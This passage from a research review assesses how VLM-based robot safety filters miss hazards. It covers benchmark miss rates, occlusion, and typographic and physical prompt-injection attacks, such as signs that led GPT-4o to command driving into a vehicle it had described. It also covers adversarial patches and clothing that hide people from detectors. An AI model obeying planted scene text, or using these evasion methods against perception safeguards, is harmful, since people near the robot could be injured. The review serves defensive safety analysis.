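However, the way Yao and colleagues built the benchmark suggests that searching is only part of the problem. They had GPT-5.5 screen the candidate hazards, giving it ten views of each along with the hazard type and the objects involved, and kept only those it judged clearly visible and convincing. The same model later found 31.2% of the hazards on its own. As in LBJ-Bench, confirming a hazard already pointed out was much easier than noticing it.

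Training on example inspections from other simulated homes raised the F1 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, from 18.7% to 45.3%. That is higher than any commercial model's score in the comparison, but the trained model still missed 62.9% of the hazards.

*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on 1,707 questions about indoor hazards in real and generated images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the correct description from four options 91.4% of the time, but scored 71.1 out of 100 for accuracy when it had to describe the hazards itself. Yu and colleagues conclude that choosing among options is easier than finding hazards unaided.

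The comparison is limited, partly because the multiple-choice questions used still images, whereas the open questions used generated videos and panoramas, often with several hazards at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed the opposite pattern, with 55.0% on multiple choice and 76.3 on the open questions. The accuracy score penalises both missed and invented hazards, so it is not a miss rate. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

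Older models also had trouble with real industrial footage. Abdullah, Rawat and Vyas (2025) report in *iSafetyBench* that GPT-4o identified 45.4% of the labelled actions in hazardous clips and 59.1% in routine ones.

### Mistaking the unusual for the dangerous

VLMs appear to miss few hazards when they are asked whether a scene contains one. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) asked six models this question and, separately, whether anything in the scene was out of place. Across three ways of prompting with images, the models recognised between 79% and 99% of the hazardous scenes. Their precision was lower, between 60% and 82%, because they often treated unusual scenes as dangerous. In one image from an earlier dataset, ketchup on a person was mistaken for blood.

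High recall is easy to reach in this test. Indukuri and colleagues used equal numbers of images from four classes, two of them hazardous, so a model that called every scene hazardous would have 100% recall and 50% precision. Ministral 14B, reasoning step by step, had 99% recall and 60% precision, which means it flagged about two-thirds of the scenes without a hazard. GPT-4.1, given four worked examples, caught 90% of the hazardous scenes and flagged a little over a fifth of the others.

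The test also uses one verdict for the whole image, so a model can get the right answer while flagging the wrong object. AEGIS might then build its only keep-out region around something harmless but odd-looking. The results are preliminary, as Indukuri and colleagues acknowledge, because the balanced comparison has only about 100 images per class and non-experts labelled them.

### Noticing that the robot has hit something

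If the VLM misses a hazard at the start, a second query might still catch the mistake once the arm touches the object. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested how well eleven VLMs can do this. Each model received external and wrist camera images of a single moment in a simulated episode, along with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". It had to decide whether the robot had violated the rule, for example by touching the bottle or knocking it over. Half of the 500 moments showed a violation.

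Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy but missed 43.6% of the violations. GPT-5.5 missed 47.2%, and two of the open models missed all of them. RoboBrain2.0-32B missed only 14.4% but raised a false alarm on 64.4% of the safe moments. Ten-frame sequences did not help, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 missed 62.4% of the violations in them and GPT-5.5 missed 64.0%.

The prompt named the object to avoid, so the models didn't miss these hazards because they failed to think of them. The models also had trouble with simpler spatial questions. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the object nearest the gripper in 52.2% of cases, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 73.0%. A contact check using models like these would be a weak backup for a missing keep-out region, and it could react only after the arm had touched the blade or the hand.

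The miss rates from the four tests that allow one to be calculated are:

| Test | What the model had to do | Range of miss rates across models |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Say whether a hazardous instruction is risky | 1.1% to 52.0% |
| Indukuri and colleagues | Say whether a scene contains a hazard | 1% to 21% |
| *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* | Say from one moment whether the robot has disturbed a named object | 14.4% to 100% |
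| Yao and colleagues | Find and name each hazard, without extra training | 68.8% to 98.6% |

The models and scenes differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the question. The last row is the closest match for a system that must name hazards without being told what to look for, subject to the reservation about searching. If an attack paper reports only how often a model misses a hazard under attack, most of those misses could be ones the model would make without an attack.

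### Partly covered objects

Household objects often block the camera's view of one another, which researchers call occlusion. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how well 22 VLMs understand it. They took photographs in which the target object was fully visible and added a generated object that sometimes covered part of it, so they knew exactly what was hidden. Their occlusion rate is the fraction of the target object's pixels that are hidden.

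Many of the models that Liu and colleagues tested did no better than chance when asked whether an object was partly hidden. They tended to report hidden parts only when the evidence was overwhelming, and their predictions of an object's full appearance got worse as more of it was covered. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat, but the models still did worse than people. The study did not test hazards, and it excluded images in which the target was too heavily covered to recognise. Still, the results suggest that if a cloth covered a knife's blade, a VLM might take the visible handle for a complete, harmless object.

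A detector can also fail after the VLM has named the hazard correctly. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that a recent model had an F1 of 81.2% on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, when a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At a threshold of 0.95, the F1 fell to 22.8%.

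Under the looser threshold, a box that contains only half of a knife, and nothing else, counts as correct because its overlap is exactly 0.5. In AEGIS, the other half could then fall outside the keep-out region. Covering part of the knife might have the same effect if the detector draws its box around only the visible part.

An object's position also affects whether a detector finds it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors on street photographs with generated objects inserted at random places. Whether Grounding DINO, the detector that AEGIS uses, missed an object depended more on where the object was in the scene than on which scene it was. The places where objects were missed also changed with the wording of the prompt and from one detector to another. If the same happens on a tabletop, detecting a knife in one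 spot is weak evidence that the detector will find the same knife 20 centimetres away.

The robot's policy also cannot be relied on to compensate when a hazard is hard to see. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) measured the task success rates of several VLAs as other objects covered more of the scene. When the object they had to handle was covered, most did much worse under heavy occlusion than under light occlusion. The benchmark does not count collisions with hidden hazards, but its results show that covering an object can disrupt the policy as well as the perception steps that feed the filter.

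### Objects that blend in

Some objects are hard to see even when nothing covers them. A steel knife has little contrast against a steel worktop, and a white cup may blend into a white tablecloth. *Modality-Agnostic Prompt Learning for Multi-Modal Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) notes that methods designed for such cases still struggle when an object blends deeply into a complex background, and that its outline may be ambiguous or missing. Researchers have therefore combined colour images with depth, infrared or polarisation data.

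Depth should help with the cup, which rises well above the table. It may not help with the knife, because a blade lying flat can be thinner than the noise in the depth image. Clear glass is difficult for both colour and depth cameras. It mostly shows the colour of whatever is behind it, and many depth cameras rely on infrared light that passes through glass or reflects away from the sensor. The depth camera may then record the table behind the glass, or nothing.

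None of the hazard benchmarks above reports a separate miss rate for clear glass, objects that blend into the background or partly covered blades. Yao and colleagues screened their hazards for visibility, and Chang and colleagues made sure the camera could see all of theirs. Their miss rates therefore apply to relatively favourable viewing conditions, and would probably be higher for hazards that are partly covered or blend into the background.

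### Hazards that no camera can see

No VLM can find a hand that is entirely behind a box, because the image contains no trace of it. This is a different problem from a VLM leaving a visible knife out of its answer.

The robot can at least work out where it cannot see. Suppose a camera is at height H above the table, and the far edge of a box of height b is at horizontal distance x from the camera. An object of height a is completely out of sight if it lies behind the box within a distance of

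s = x(b − a) / (H − b)

If the camera is 0.8 m high and the far edge of a 0.2 m high box is 0.9 m away, the box can hide a 3 cm thick hand anywhere in the first 25 cm behind it. A gripper moving at 0.2 m/s would cross that space in about 1.3 seconds.

The software can calculate this region from the depth image and treat it with caution, for example by slowing the arm or looking from another angle first. It has no comparable way to identify visible objects that the VLM has wrongly left out. Better recognition would reduce those misses but would not detect the hand behind the box.

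A hazard may also move in or out of view. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system names the hazard only once, so a hand that is behind the box at that moment gets no keep-out region, even if it later comes into full view.

If a cloth completely covers a knife, the depth camera can still detect the cloth and perhaps a bump in it, so a filter that builds collision constraints from geometry may keep the arm from pressing down there. But the VLM can identify only the cloth, and a system that treats cloth as soft and harmless would add no extra margin around the blade.

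Experiments on covering should report misses of fully hidden hazards separately from misses of partly covered ones. A miss with half of the object in view is evidence about the model, but if none of it is in view, the miss reflects the camera's position. A simulator makes the cases easy to separate because it can count how many of the hazard's pixels are visible to the camera.

### Telling deliberate covering from clutter

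An image of a tea towel covering a knife doesn't show whether someone dropped the towel there or put it there to hide the blade. Computed patches may contain patterns that are rare in a kitchen, but an attacker who covers a hazard can use an object that belongs there.

Detection is even harder because attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose that one covered object in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary cases. Only about one alarm in 560 would be genuine. Any detector whose false alarms are much more common than attacks has the same problem.

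To act safely, the robot does not need to know whether someone hid a hazard on purpose. A blade under a towel is just as dangerous if it got there by accident, so the same caution is appropriate. Intent matters more when estimating how often such scenes will occur, because an attacker can choose and repeat one of the worst arrangements, which come up only occasionally in ordinary clutter.

A fair test of covering as an attack would therefore compare three versions of each scene: one with the hazard in plain view, one with the cover placed at random, and one with the cover placed where the attacker chooses. The difference in miss rate between the first two measures the effect of ordinary clutter. Only the additional misses in the third version can be attributed to the attacker's choice of position.

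## Can printed words make a hazard pass as harmless?

A typographic attack adds printed or handwritten words that conflict with the knife's appearance, but leaves the knife in plain view instead of covering part of it. The simplest versions need only pen and paper, and require no access to the robot's software or knowledge of its model.

Printed words can cause two kinds of failure. In relabelling, the model identifies the object as whatever the text says it is, so it might record a knife as a sponge. In overriding, the model identifies the knife correctly, and may even describe the danger, but treats it as harmless because of the text. A tester can tell the two apart by asking the model what the object is and, separately, whether the robot needs to avoid it. Misnaming the knife is relabelling, while naming it correctly but answering that the robot can ignore it is overriding.

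### What happens to the list of constraints

A relabelled object stays on the list, but under the wrong name. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the robot then applies the wrong rules to that object. In AEGIS, the wrong name matters only if it causes the detector to locate a different object.

Overriding can remove a hazard from the list, if a VLM relies on a reassuring notice and leaves out a knife that it would otherwise have named correctly. It can also keep the hazard on the list but weaken the constraint. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) presents AlphaAdj, a filter in which a VLM scores how much caution a scene needs, and the score sets α in the CBF condition. When a real mobile robot approached a person, the caution score rose, α fell and the robot steered clearly around the person.

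If words in the scene kept the caution score low, α would stay high. Suppose α(h) is 10h normally and 2h under caution. With 5 centimetres of clearance left, the robot could approach at up to 0.5 m/s normally, but only 0.1 m/s under caution. Neither setting lets it cross the boundary if the robot's measurements are exact, but the faster approach leaves less room for an error in measuring the person's position or for a sudden movement.

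Even without an attacker, models often recognize a hazard but misjudge it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports tests of three VLMs on 60 pairs of images. The models correctly answered a question about what the images showed for 48 to 51 of the pairs, but gave the correct safety verdict for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had answered the content question correctly. An attacker trying to override a hazard would be targeting the safety verdict, which is already unreliable.

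### Why words compete with appearance

Brunke and colleagues use a model called CLIP to name objects. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) explain in *Not What You Asked For* that CLIP's developers trained its image and text encoders together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that each picture ends up close to its caption in a shared embedding space. As a side effect, a photograph of an object's written name can end up near the same text as a photograph of the object itself.

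When an image contains both an object and a word, the two pull the embedding in different directions. As a simplified model, suppose the image's embedding is a weighted mix of one embedding for the object and one for the word, with weight w on the word. Its similarity to any name t is then proportional to

(1 − w) · s_object(t) + w · s_word(t)

where s_object and s_word are the similarities that the object and the word would each have to that name on their own.

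The gaps between these scores can be small. In the simulated homes that Iranmanesh and Liu used, CLIP gave the object the robot had to fetch a similarity of 0.28 to 0.30 with its name, while other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. Suppose a knife scores 0.29 for "knife" and 0.20 for a harmless name, and the written word scores 0.20 for "knife" and 0.29 for the harmless name. The label flips once w passes 0.5. If a cloth covering part of the knife lowers its "knife" score to 0.24, the label flips at about w = 0.31. Real embeddings don't mix this neatly, but the example suggests that partial covering and misleading text could reinforce each other.

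A chat-style VLM such as GPT-4o also has an image encoder, but a language model generates the answer from the encoder's output. That answer can describe a knife with a note beside it. CLIP cannot distinguish the knife from the note in this way, because it reduces the whole image to a single point in the embedding space.

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of relabelling with real photographs. Nine people took 1,162 pictures of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words or short phrases. The researchers also made a clean copy of every picture by painting over the writing in the note's colour, so a difference in accuracy between the two versions comes from the word, not the note.

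They tested 99 CLIP-type models, which had to match each picture to either the object's name or the name on the note. Average accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower when the words were visible. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the written word for about two-thirds of the pictures. SigLIP, which also places images and text in one space, fell from 99.2% to 81.4%. Models with the same architecture but different training data scored between 68% and 92% on the pictures with words, while the number of parameters had no noticeable effect.

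The only wrong answer available in this test is the word on the note, so every error is a relabelling. A robot's naming step usually has more options. The system of Brunke and colleagues can mistake an object for what the written word names only if its list of category names contains that word or one close to it in meaning. Otherwise, the word might still push the system towards a third name. The software also combines many views of each object, so a word legible in only a few of them would have less influence. The 26-point drop is good evidence that a CLIP-based naming step is vulnerable to misleading text, but it doesn't predict how often such a step would mislabel a knife on a table.

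Westerhoff and colleagues gave eleven chat-style models the same two options as a multiple-choice question. An 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model, which uses the OpenAI image encoder that did so badly on its own, lost 58.6 points. GPT-4o lost only 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model can partly make up for a weak image encoder. Size alone does not ensure this, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model still lost 27.9 points.

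### Results on newer models

Text that merely names a wrong object has little effect on some 2026 models. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added on-screen text to videos and counted how often a model gave the answer that the text suggested. On questions about what was visible, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave that answer in 1.5% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.6%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model from 2025, in 50.3%.

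The two Gemini models did much worse on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about video and sound. Here the added text stated a wrong answer, which the models gave in 41.0% and 56.7% of cases, compared with about 10% without the text.

One possible reason is that the text now answered the question directly instead of only naming an object. Another is that the questions were harder. On clean videos, the two models got 97% of the simpler visual questions right but only 67% and 69% of the WorldSense questions, so they had weaker evidence to weigh against the text. Home inspections by Yao and colleagues showed that VLMs also have difficulty finding hazards, so a hazard query may be more like a WorldSense question than simple object naming.

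Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested which property of misleading text causes wrong answers. They edited only the text area in 600 image-and-question pairs with misleading text. With the text intact, two VLMs answered 57.1% of the questions correctly on average. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring it or switching the font, raised that to 64.6%. Removing or replacing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

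In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues found that the text's influence depended largely on whether it was relevant to the question. A statement about safety is relevant to what the robot must avoid, so it may influence constraint extraction more than the object names in SCAM, which are relevant to what an object is.

### A robot that picks up the wrong object

Iranmanesh and Liu tested in simulation how relabelling affects a robot's actions. Their robot, from a benchmark called HomeRobot, had to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and put it down somewhere else. The attacker placed a sticker in the home bearing the target object's name. This requires brief access to the home and a rough idea of what the robot usually fetches.

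With no attack, the robot completed only 10 of the 1,199 episodes and reached the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu ran the attack on these 59, because in the rest the robot might have failed regardless of the sticker. The robot picked up something other than the target in 40 of the 59 episodes, or 67.8%. In the remaining 19, the sticker's similarity score never reached the threshold for a match, which they attribute to viewing angle and obstructions.

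Iranmanesh and Liu attacked a modified version of HomeRobot. According to them, its own detector, DETIC, is not susceptible to written words, so they added a CLIP classifier that could overrule DETIC's labels. The 67.8% therefore applies to a robot that relies on CLIP to identify its target.

The error also differs from the one hazard suppression requires, because the sticker made something pass as the target rather than making a dangerous object pass as harmless. In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, the sticker was partly visible behind a knife, and the robot mistook the knife for the target.

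These three cases are the closest the experiment comes to hiding a hazard. If a safety filter exempts the target, a knife mislabeled as the target would lose its keep-out region, and the robot would also try to grasp it. The wrong label would persist because this robot stored labels in a map of the home and did not check them again before grasping. But three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the robot had no safety filter, so the experiment could not show a constraint being lost.

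### When the model sees the danger and proceeds

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that aims to change a robot's decisions with a sign. An automated search chose the sign's wording and look by testing candidates against the target model. The attacker must know the robot's task and its model's prompt, and be able to query the model in advance, but does not need access to the model's internals. Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a small open model, InternVL2.5, both of which are now old.

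In one test, a drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty rooftop or one crowded with people. GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof when there was no sign, but chose it in 72.8% of cases when there was one. On images not used to design the sign, the rate was 71.4%. InternVL2.5 chose the crowded roof in 15.5% of cases without the sign and 66.4% with it. If the sign never corrected a wrong choice, it turned about 60% of InternVL2.5's correct choices into wrong ones.

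Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them on a small real vehicle. They placed a second vehicle directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign and in 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 17.4% and 54.3%.

GPT-4o's explanation in one of these cases clearly shows overriding. The model described the vehicle ahead and the sign on it, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign to mean that moving forward was safe, and gave the command to proceed. The sign had not hidden the vehicle from the model or made the model mistake it for something else. Burbano and colleagues do not report how often the explanations mentioned the risk, and a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision.

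The 87.8% overstates the danger for a robot with a safety filter, which would still check the command to proceed as a nominal action. Since GPT-4o described the collision risk, a separate query about what to avoid might well have listed the vehicle ahead. The filter would then have stopped the robot in front of it, whatever the planner commanded. The test vehicle had no such filter, and Burbano and colleagues did not test whether the same sign would change the answer to a hazard query.

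The rooftop test is closer to constraint extraction because the model has to judge which place is safe. Burbano and colleagues repeated it in a flight simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but adding a sign to the debris-covered roof made it land there in 92% of runs. The model's explanation described the clear roof as apparently empty but gave the other roof's explicit indication of safety as the reason for choosing it. CORE, the navigation system of Ravichandran and colleagues, uses its VLM for a similar judgement, marking surfaces as safe or unsafe.

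Wording mattered more than appearance, which fits the results of Lu and colleagues. In the rooftop test with GPT-4o, signs succeeded in 6.3% of cases when the search optimised only their appearance. Plain signs with optimised wording succeeded in 25.5%, and signs with both optimised succeeded in 72.8%.

### When text is the best evidence

In another test by Burbano and colleagues, text still made GPT-4o misidentify an object. A drone had to find a particular police force's patrol car. Grounding DINO, the detector that AEGIS also uses, proposed candidate cars, and GPT-4o checked each one against the description. GPT-4o never accepted a civilian car without misleading text on it, but accepted one with such text in 92% of cases.

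The sticky notes in SCAM lowered the same family of models' scores by only 2.7 points. Searching for the wording may account for some of the difference, but the kind of object probably matters too. People normally identify a car's police force by its markings, whereas a note beside a clock is not reliable evidence about the clock.

Household hazards differ in the same way. A VLM can recognise a knife by its shape, but it has to rely on the label to tell whether an opaque bottle contains water or drain cleaner. A false label may therefore disguise a container's hazardous contents more easily than a blade or a hand. SCAM does not settle this, because Westerhoff and colleagues did not sort their objects by danger.

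### Reading a note and obeying it

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used a set-up closer to the table scene. They photographed a robot arm's workspace with a printed note on the table and asked VLMs to plan which basket a piece of fruit should go into. They counted an attack as successful if the VLM produced the plan the attacker wanted, which was usually to put the fruit in the wrong basket. A neutral note never led to that plan.

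The models also gave brief reasons for their plans, and 99.9% of the successful attacks came with reasons that mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues could therefore split the attack success rate into two factors:

attack success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied after mentioning it | Attack success rate |
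|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The attack had similar success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for different reasons. GPT-4o's outputs mentioned the note less often, but usually followed it when they did. The success rate alone doesn't show this difference, which affects which defence is likely to help.

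Ordinary labels, such as one stating a basket's supposed purpose, never made any of the models treat a hazard as harmless. Notes written to look like official instructions, including safety notices, succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the operator had worded the command. A more explicit command did not always prevent the attack. Notes meant to rewrite the sorting rule always failed when the command stated no rule, but when it did state one, they succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

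Fruit in the wrong basket is not a safety hazard, and the notes conflicted with an operator's order rather than with a visible danger. Still, the second finding is a reason for caution with prompts that spell out safety rules, since stating a rule may give an attacker something to contradict in a note.

In other tests, models followed misleading text much less often. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on image editing and household robot tasks. Most of the models could read the added text well, but in a comparison with no defences, misleading text succeeded in at most 11.5% of cases, and never with GPT-5. The success measure was loose because it counted any plan closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's.

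The low figures are only partly reassuring, because several models ignored useful text as well. GPT-5 acted on helpful notices, such as a warning that an item must not be used, in only 3.7% of cases. GPT-4o acted on them in 65% and on misleading text in 8%. Some hazards can be recognised only from a sign, since wet paint and wet floors can look dry. A model that ignores all text in the scene would leave those hazards off the list even without an attack. Defences that block or mask text have the same problem.

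### Text size and viewing conditions

A robot's camera may see a sign from far away, at an angle or out of focus. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how such conditions affect typographic attacks on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of text and counted how often each model complied. The experiment included no objects or hazards, so its success rates are weak evidence about robots, but how those rates change with legibility is more relevant.

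With the smallest text, letters of 6 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4o to 23.9% for Qwen3-VL-4B. They rose steeply up to about 10 pixels, then levelled off once the models could read the text. By contrast, the accuracy of the CLIP-type models in SCAM kept falling as the sticky note took up more of the picture. This fits the simplified model above, in which a larger word gets more weight in the embedding, whereas a chat-style VLM mainly needs to be able to read it.

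Blur and rotation affected the models unevenly:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Rotated by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |

Balakrishnan and colleagues also measured the distance between each image and its own text in the embedding space of two other models. Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across the twelve text sizes. Much of this correlation probably comes from the smallest sizes, where distance was greatest and success lowest. Above about 10 pixels, the distance generally kept shrinking while success hardly changed. The measure may help check whether a model can read a sign, but it is less useful for predicting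 whether the model will act on the sign.

A robot's movement makes these conditions harder to interpret. An arm with a fixed camera may see a note from one unfavourable angle throughout a task. A mobile robot will probably pass through a position where it can read the note, and if it stores what it infers there, as the household robot did, one clear view may be enough to mislead it.

### Which results involve a lost hazard

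None of the attack studies above measured how many hazards a model drops from its list when misleading text is added to a scene. Burbano and colleagues' rooftop tests come closest, because a sign made the model judge a dangerous roof safe when it normally avoided that roof. But choosing between two roofs is simpler than listing objects on a table, and the results come from old models.

The vehicle test also involved a real hazard, but the model's explanation still mentioned it, so the sign might have changed the command without removing it from a separate hazard list. In the household simulation, only the three knife cases involved a dangerous object. The remaining experiments tested naming, question answering or obedience to instructions, and most included nothing dangerous for the model to overlook.

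The evidence suggests that a system that names objects with CLIP is most exposed to relabelling, since one written word can change the label and the rules that follow from it. A simple wrong name rarely misleads recent chat-style VLMs. Their larger risk is probably overriding, because they can read a notice and treat it as evidence that a hazard they have recognised is safe.

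## Can patches and camouflage make a person or object disappear?

A hiding patch needs no words, so unlike a misleading note, it doesn't depend on the model being able to read. But it takes more preparation, because the attacker has to compute its pattern against a detector. This usually requires a copy of that detector, or at least the chance to query it many times. Anyone can download Grounding DINO, the detector in AEGIS.

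There is strong evidence that patterned clothing can hide people from conventional detectors. The evidence is weaker for the models that robots use to find hazards, and there is almost none for knives and glasses.

### How a hiding patch works

A detector proposes many candidate boxes, gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1, and keeps those that score above a threshold. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, measure how far a box is from disappearing with a margin:

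g = log(score) − log(threshold)

The detector keeps a box as long as the margin g is positive. Suppose a person's box scores 0.80 and the threshold is 0.30. The margin is log(0.80/0.30), or about 0.98. A pattern that halves the score to 0.40 leaves a margin of 0.29, so the detector still detects the person. If the score falls to 0.25, the margin is −0.18 and the detector drops the box.

The attacker's software finds such a pattern by adding a trial pattern to many images of the target, running the detector on them and adjusting the colours to lower the score.

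Lowering one box's score is rarely enough to hide a person, because a detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same person. Many detectors keep the highest-scoring box and discard its neighbours as duplicates. If three boxes on one person score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45, and a pattern lowers these scores to 0.24, 0.35 and 0.20, the first box disappears, but the second is no longer discarded as a duplicate and takes its place. The person disappears only if the largest of the three margins is negative. Xu and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only when no remaining "person" box matches them.

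Mislabeling an object can be easier than hiding it, because in Brunke and colleagues' system a wrong name only has to outscore the right one. *VFACamou* (2026), which describes camouflage against drone cameras, notes that lowering the "person" score may still leave an accurate box around the body. A filter that builds collision constraints from geometry could still use that box, but AEGIS could lose it, because AEGIS searches for a particular phrase that the box might no longer match.

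### From a cardboard square to patterned clothes

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used a patch to hide people from a detector, and as far as they knew, they were the first to do so. Earlier patches had targeted stop signs, which, unlike people, all look alike. The 2019 patch fitted on a board about 40 centimetres square, and they computed it with full access to the detector, YOLOv2.

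In a digital test, YOLOv2 still found 26.5% of the people with the best patch on them, and 87.1% of those with a patch of random noise. The figure without a patch was 100% by definition, because the team used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. They also filmed people holding a printed patch. The printed patch seemed to work well if held in the right position, but the team judged this by eye and gave no success rate. The patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture.

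One of their patches, meant to hide a person, came to resemble a teddy bear. YOLOv2 labelled it as one, so the attack was partly relabelling rather than hiding.

A flat board covers little of the body and works best from the front. Later researchers therefore spread the pattern over clothing. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, compared several such designs on a simulated person, using a newer detector, YOLOv5:

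| Pattern | Hidden as a single patch | Hidden when repeated over the whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal (2026) | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Random camouflage over the whole outfit hid the person in 12.8% of images, and the 2019 method did no better as a single patch. That method was far more effective when its pattern covered all the clothes. Wang and colleagues' design, which looks like military camouflage, hid the person in 97.5% of images.

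They also tested their camouflage on nine other detectors, two of them based on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A pattern computed for one detector often worked on others. For example, the pattern for YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLOv5 in 75.8% of images and from FCOS in 97.2%. These pairs are among the stronger ones, but they show much better transfer than Thys and colleagues found.

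Transformer detectors can be fooled, but some results suggest that they are harder to fool than other detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's scores, not its internals. By a strict measure of suppression, it succeeded in 89.7% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 77.5% on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), RF-DETR, a recent transformer detector, kept an average precision of 72.7% under a person-hiding patch, with no defence. Average precision reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right, so this figure does not directly give the share of people hidden.

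### Angle, distance and light

Wang and colleagues had their camouflage made into real clothes, which hid the wearer in over 90% of images from most directions. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that real clothes hid people from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.1% of images. The clothes worked less well from the side, probably because the camera saw less of the pattern.

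Distance weakens the effect too. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' camouflage hid the person in 95.9% of images at 3 metres, 93.0% at 6 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage hid the person in 16.8% of images at 3 metres and 32.2% at 9 metres, because people who look smaller are harder to detect. If Wang and colleagues' camouflage works in every image where random camouflage does, it hides the person in about 95% of the remaining images at 3 metres and about 42% at 9 metres.

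This does not protect a robot arm, because its camera is usually within a metre or two of the table. The viewing angle might help a little, since a camera mounted above a table looks steeply down. The attack's success rate in simulation fell from 98.8% at 5 degrees above horizontal to 88.9% at 30 degrees, the steepest angle tested.

These rates are for single images, and a robot that keeps checking has more chances to detect the hazard. If the images were independent, a pattern with a 95.9% success rate would work on ten in a row about 66% of the time, while one with a 60.8% rate would do so less than 1% of the time. Consecutive images are not independent, so the true figures would be higher. A system that looks for hazards only once, like Agarwal and Raghunathan's, cannot catch a hazard it missed the first time.

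The effect of light is less well measured. Wang and colleagues simulated sun, rain, dusk and night, and filmed the real clothes indoors and outdoors, but they do not report a success rate for each condition.

Adding or switching to a thermal camera does not necessarily solve the problem. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothing against a thermal-image detector. The clothing hid the wearer in 80.1% of images indoors and 76.9% outdoors, compared with 26.5% and 23.0% for a random pattern and 7% to 8% for ordinary clothes. The effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports clothes that evaded several detectors combining visible and thermal images, in tests with five volunteers at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

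### Some images are easier to attack than others

Xu and colleagues asked whether one can tell in advance how hard it will be to hide a person in a given image. They start from the margin g and measure how steeply it falls as the image changes. Roughly, the change needed to remove a box is

r ≈ g / ‖∇g‖

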